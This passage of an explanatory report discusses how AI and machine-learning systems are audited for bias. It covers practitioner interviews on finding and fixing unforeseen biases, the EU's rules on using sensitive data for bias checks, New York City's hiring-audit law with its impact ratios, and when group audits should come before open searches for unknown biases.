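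The same tendency might help explain why cases about gender ranked below those about race and politics. Several participants found it believable that non-binary people would want privacy, and some thought non-binary people might be avoiding discrimination. But a few participants rejected the category altogether. Alexander and colleagues say that their results don't establish the cause of the low ranking.

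They recommend using such rankings to guide further investigation, but not treating a low rank as proof that a disparity is harmless. They also suggest recording disagreements and including people from the groups concerned. In three of the situations, all or nearly all of the non-binary characters acted the same way. They made their own name tag in the first, walked to a quieter restroom in the second and waited for an enclosed service window in the third. The three ranked 276th, 68th and 248th out of 306, so a team with time for only the top 50 would have reviewed none of them.

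## What practitioners say stands in the way

In interviews, people who build AI systems and datasets say they have difficulty deciding what to check, before they even have a slice to misread. They also describe finding biases that nobody has the authority or budget to deal with.

Most of the evidence comes from four studies:

- Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 people who work on machine learning products.
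- Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations about access to demographic data. About 80% of them worked in the United States.
- Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a manager from each team, and seven of the teams also attended two 90-minute workshops to plan a group audit of their own product.
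- Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had put together datasets that were meant to be fair.

All four research teams recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, and Holstein and colleagues also sought out teams whose products had been in the news for bias. The participants probably care about bias more than most of their colleagues do, so the studies show which difficulties remain when people want to find biases, but they can't show how common each difficulty is.

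None of the studies tested a discovery tool. The latest interviews took place in March 2024, when methods that use a language model to propose biases were only starting to appear, so complaints about missing tools are partly out of date. But a better search algorithm would do little for practitioners who lack data, authority or money.

### Deciding where to look

Several teams in the study by Holstein and colleagues met to imagine everything that could go wrong with their product, then tested for it. They still tended to learn of serious problems from customers or the press. One software engineer said that after the model is released, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release. Interviewees contrasted this with security, where their teams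 looked for weaknesses before anyone complained.

About 170 of the survey respondents answered a question on whether their team had ever found a possible fairness problem, and 49% said yes. Of the rest, 80% suspected that their product had undetected problems, though their suspicion isn't evidence that it did.

Practitioners found it hard to choose which groups to check, because the usual ones may not be the ones that matter. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that for essay-marking software, the important division might be between native and non-native speakers. A list of groups made by one health worker or recruiter is also of little use to another. Some practitioners interviewed by Andrus and colleagues wanted to check combinations of attributes, but there were too many for a small team to cover. A few used written complaints from clients and users to decide which groups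 to examine.

A participant in the workshops run by Madaio and colleagues wanted the company to end the uncertainty with a single list of groups for all its products. Teams would no longer have to write their own lists, but the shared one would still include only the groups its writers had thought of. The dataset curators had a related problem with shortcut features. Several tried to keep misleading correlations out of their data, including ones unrelated to any social group, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that listing them all is virtually impossible, which is a good reason to search the data instead.

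Practitioners still have to decide what a search should measure. One team in the workshops made software that suggests text as people type, and normally judged it by how often users accepted the suggestions. The team doubted that this would reveal unfairness, since people can accept suggestions that don't serve them well. Another team made a fraud detector for money-transfer companies. Government auditors wanted it to be strict, while the companies didn't want it to flag too many of their clients. The companies got their way, and the people whose payments it might wrongly block had no part in the discussion. A slice discovery method run on that detector would have found different slices depending on who chose the metric.

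### Getting data that give a slice a meaning

Nearly everyone Andrus and colleagues interviewed described access to demographic data as a major obstacle. Companies that collected their own data usually had users' age and gender but rarely their race, except in hiring, health care and sometimes finance. One interviewee said gender got priority because the team could act on it. Auditors therefore tend to look for biases involving the attributes they have labels for.

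Discovery avoids the need for labels during the search, but not afterwards. The Dutch student-grant audit, for example, needed official statistics to connect its clusters with migration background. Other teams tried to fill the gap in several ways:

- One hiring company guessed sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses. It called the tool the "SETHtimator", found it unreliable and decided not to use it.
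- An education company could get demographic figures for whole schools. But in some schools only gifted or remedial pupils used the product, so the figures could be wrong for its actual users.
- US lenders must collect data on race for mortgages, but the law nearly bars them from doing so for other credit. Compliance staff estimate race from surnames and addresses, test the finished model and send it back if it discriminates. The engineers never see the data, so they may not learn what went wrong.
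- Three of the workshop teams considered using their own employees' data. One participant pointed out that this would cover only people who type and talk like the system's builders.

Collecting more data about people might not be the right answer. When a social media company asked users whether they would share more about themselves, the users objected because they worried about what the company would then hide from them. Andrus and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend lowering the barriers to collecting data, and argue for involving the people concerned in decisions about how organisations use their data.

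### Judging whether a find is real

When interviewees received a complaint, they wanted to know whether the failure was part of a pattern, partly because colleagues would not act on a single example. A manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that a hundred examples of the same failure would make it much easier to get the problem fixed. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 62% said a tool for finding more examples would be very or extremely useful.

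Such tools now exist, because embeddings make it easy to retrieve similar inputs. But the tools also have to retrieve similar inputs that the model got right, or users can make the same mistake as the students who described slices of photographs.

Tests with only a few users can easily miss a fault. A chatbot researcher said that her team's studies had eight or ten participants at a time. If a fault affects one user in twenty, a group of ten has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of including nobody affected.

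An engineer working on automated essay marking suspected that the human markers were biased. He or she imagined software that could rewrite an essay in another group's style without changing its content, so that auditors could give both versions to the markers. Language models can now write such counterfactual pairs in bulk, although in the loan and hiring experiments the models often changed more than the intended attribute.

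Teams also lack the knowledge needed to find some biases. Customers of one image captioning service complained that it recognised celebrities from some countries but not others. The developer could recognise Beyoncé, but nobody on the team could say whether a photograph showed a particular celebrity from Taiwan. Zhao and colleagues heard that asking annotators about the personal background that would qualify them for such work can be difficult or even illegal.

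When annotators disagree about a label, curators often settle it by majority vote, which can discard the opinion of the only annotator who understands a dialect or an insult. A slice of apparent model errors might then consist of correct predictions scored against wrong labels.

### Deciding who is responsible

Interviewees told Andrus and colleagues that almost nobody felt entitled to decide which groups mattered. When practitioners found that a product worked badly for a group, the policy team might ask why they had tested for that group when the company had no policy on it. A substantial minority had shelved work on groups outside their organisation's expectations.

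This response is especially likely when a bias is unforeseen, because nobody will have written a policy about it. It may also be unclear which department should fix it. If a classifier mistakes ECG cables for a sign of disease, the responsibility could fall to the people who collect the images, the people who train the model or the hospital that uses it.

The remedy can lie outside the system. In one health organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff investigated and found that too little information about sepsis was available in Spanish. They could act on this because they treated the model as a way to find problems anywhere in a patient's care. A team whose job was only to equalise the model's predictions might have hidden the difference.

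In most companies, volunteers did the work. Only 21% of respondents to the 2019 survey said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36% said their team gave it none. The interviewees usually got no reward for the work and often did it in their own time. Five years later, Zhao and colleagues found much the same among dataset curators, who said the responsibility fell on individuals with a strong sense of justice.

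### Paying for work with no promised result

Practitioners often had to justify even an ordinary group audit by its expected effect on business targets. One workshop participant said the team had no budget to collect or label extra data. Seven teams had two to six weeks between their workshops to continue planning, but none discussed the plan in that time.

When teams had to choose which problems to fix, they considered how severe the harm might be, but also how easy it would be to fix, how bad it would look in a newspaper and which markets mattered most. One team was able to improve its product quickly for speakers of British English, who are not an especially disadvantaged group. A participant on that team worried that launching in the richest markets first would widen the gap between those markets and the rest.

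Searching for unknown biases is harder to justify than testing for known ones because nobody can say beforehand what the search will find. It can also create a liability. Andrus and colleagues heard that lawyers weighed the benefits of testing against the risk that the results would leak or turn up in a lawsuit. Interviewees feared that a company that uncovered discrimination without a plan to correct it would be worse off legally than if it had never looked.

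Searching for biases has become cheap. The automated study of hiring, loan and admission decisions cost about $5,000. Collecting data to confirm a bias and then correcting the bias can still cost far more, so a search may leave a company with a longer list of known problems and no money to fix them. Andrus and colleagues recommend that organisations set a clear goal and decide how to empower the relevant teams before collecting demographic data. It would also make sense for an organisation to decide before a search how many possible biases it will follow up, with what budget, and who has the final say.

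### What European law restricts and allows

Companies lack data on ethnicity partly because Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits them from processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. The glossary to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these categories as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that identify a person. The list does not include sex or age.

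By contrast, *Article 10* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or have them developed, to examine their data for possible biases. The duty covers biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. To make this possible, the act originally included an exception that let these providers use special categories of data under strict conditions.

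In 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exception to providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) of all AI systems and models, according to a Council of the EU document. The EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that processing under the exception should remain "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force since that month, made the extension law. It replaces the old exception with a broader one in a new Article 4a, which keeps the words "strictly necessary".

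Anyone who relies on the exception must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
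- It records why it needed the data.

These conditions suit a search in two stages. An auditor can first look for suspicious slices without using sensitive data, then use ethnicity data to find out who is in them. By the second stage, the auditor can record a specific reason for using the ethnicity data. It would be harder to show that the data are strictly necessary at the outset, before the search has found anything. Even the second stage might not qualify if anonymous group statistics can answer the question, as they did for the Dutch student grants.

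Two of the conditions could make unknown biases harder to find. Read literally, the ban on other parties accessing the data makes it difficult to bring in an outside auditor. The organisation must also delete the data, so it may have to collect it again to interpret any new slice that a later search finds.

The duty to examine data covers more than bias against protected groups. A classifier that misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain has a bias that affects health, although no discrimination law protects people without chest drains. But the act doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider might still only compare men with women. Technical standards could clarify what is expected, but the European Union acknowledges that they are behind schedule.

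For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits looking for bias but explicitly does not require it. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the checks the act requires of deployers begin on 2 December 2027. Providers of high-risk systems may use the Article 4a exception earlier, to prepare for their own duties.

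The permission also doesn't provide any data, so a company that never asked its users about ethnicity still has to persuade them to answer. Andrus and colleagues found that legal and privacy teams often avoided using special categories of data even where the law might have allowed it, and a new exception may not change that habit.

A separate proposal, which would make it easier to use personal data for AI training, is still under negotiation. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that EU member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Some of the people who would have to apply the proposal oppose it. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) describes a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% of whom opposed letting organisations use personal data to develop and operate AI without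 consent. The question wasn't about bias audits, but auditors often have to convince a company's compliance staff.

### The groups that New York City prescribes

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that play a large part in hiring and promotion decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit must compare the sexes, the racial and ethnic categories that US employers already report to the government, and combinations of the two.

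They also prescribe the metric. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The result is called the impact ratio. An invented example shows the calculation for four of the combined groups:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 1,000 | 380 | 38% | 0.95 |
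| Black men | 500 | 170 | 34% | 0.85 |
| Black women | 500 | 150 | 30% | 0.75 |

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. Because the law includes combined groups, the published ratios would reveal a tool that accepts only blue men and green women, provided that colour and sex were among the categories it covers.

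The audit would not expose much else. The required comparisons leave out age and disability, and an auditor may exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. If a tool marks down applicants who write informally, and such applicants are equally common in every group, all the impact ratios could be close to 1.00 and the published summary would not show the preference.

The law allows a wider search but gives employers little reason to pay for one. An employer can comply without one, and anything the search finds could become evidence in a lawsuit. The European duty leaves more room to look for unexpected biases because it refers to possible biases instead of named groups. But its vagueness makes it harder to enforce, since a regulator can check whether an employer has published the required impact ratios more easily than whether a provider has searched hard enough.

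### Which audit should come first

The best argument for starting with group audits is that they test for harms known to have happened, against standards already agreed on. Discrimination law names groups because employers, lenders and officials have mistreated them. Practitioners in hiring told Andrus and colleagues that the 80% rule gave them confidence about what to correct, while those in less regulated fields were unsure what to do even when they found bias. A fixed list of groups also allows comparisons between years or employers. The slices found by a search change with the embedding and the settings, so a company could appear to improve just by searching differently.

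Planned comparisons are also better at detecting small differences. Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 25% of women, and an auditor has data on 1,000 of each. A single planned test at the 5% level has about a 70% chance of detecting the difference. If the auditor instead uses half the data for an open search and then tests ten candidates, including sex, on the other half, the chance falls to about 15%, because the test for sex has only 500 men and 500 women and uses a Bonferroni level of 0.5%. An auditor who already suspects a bias against women should therefore test for it directly.

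But a group audit can't detect problems affecting a group that is missing from its list. The list comes from past complaints and laws, and a new system can fail in new ways. No list of protected attributes would have led anyone to chest drains, or to the raters who turned against any mention of sustainability. The teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed tested for everything they could think of and still had to wait for the public to report serious problems. A search before release will miss some problems and raise false alarms, but having engineers dismiss false alarms is much less harmful than exposing users to faults that nobody looked for.

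Group audits should come first where the law names the groups and the organisation has the labels, as in hiring. If an organisation can afford only one kind of audit, it would be hard to defend searching for odd preferences about tone instead of checking whether its tool rejected Black women. Where the labels don't exist, as with most photographs and web pages, a group audit may have to wait until someone creates them, and a search for unknown biases can help decide which labels are worth paying for. After a radiologist noticed the chest drains, other researchers knew to label them and could check new models for the same fault with an ordinary group audit.
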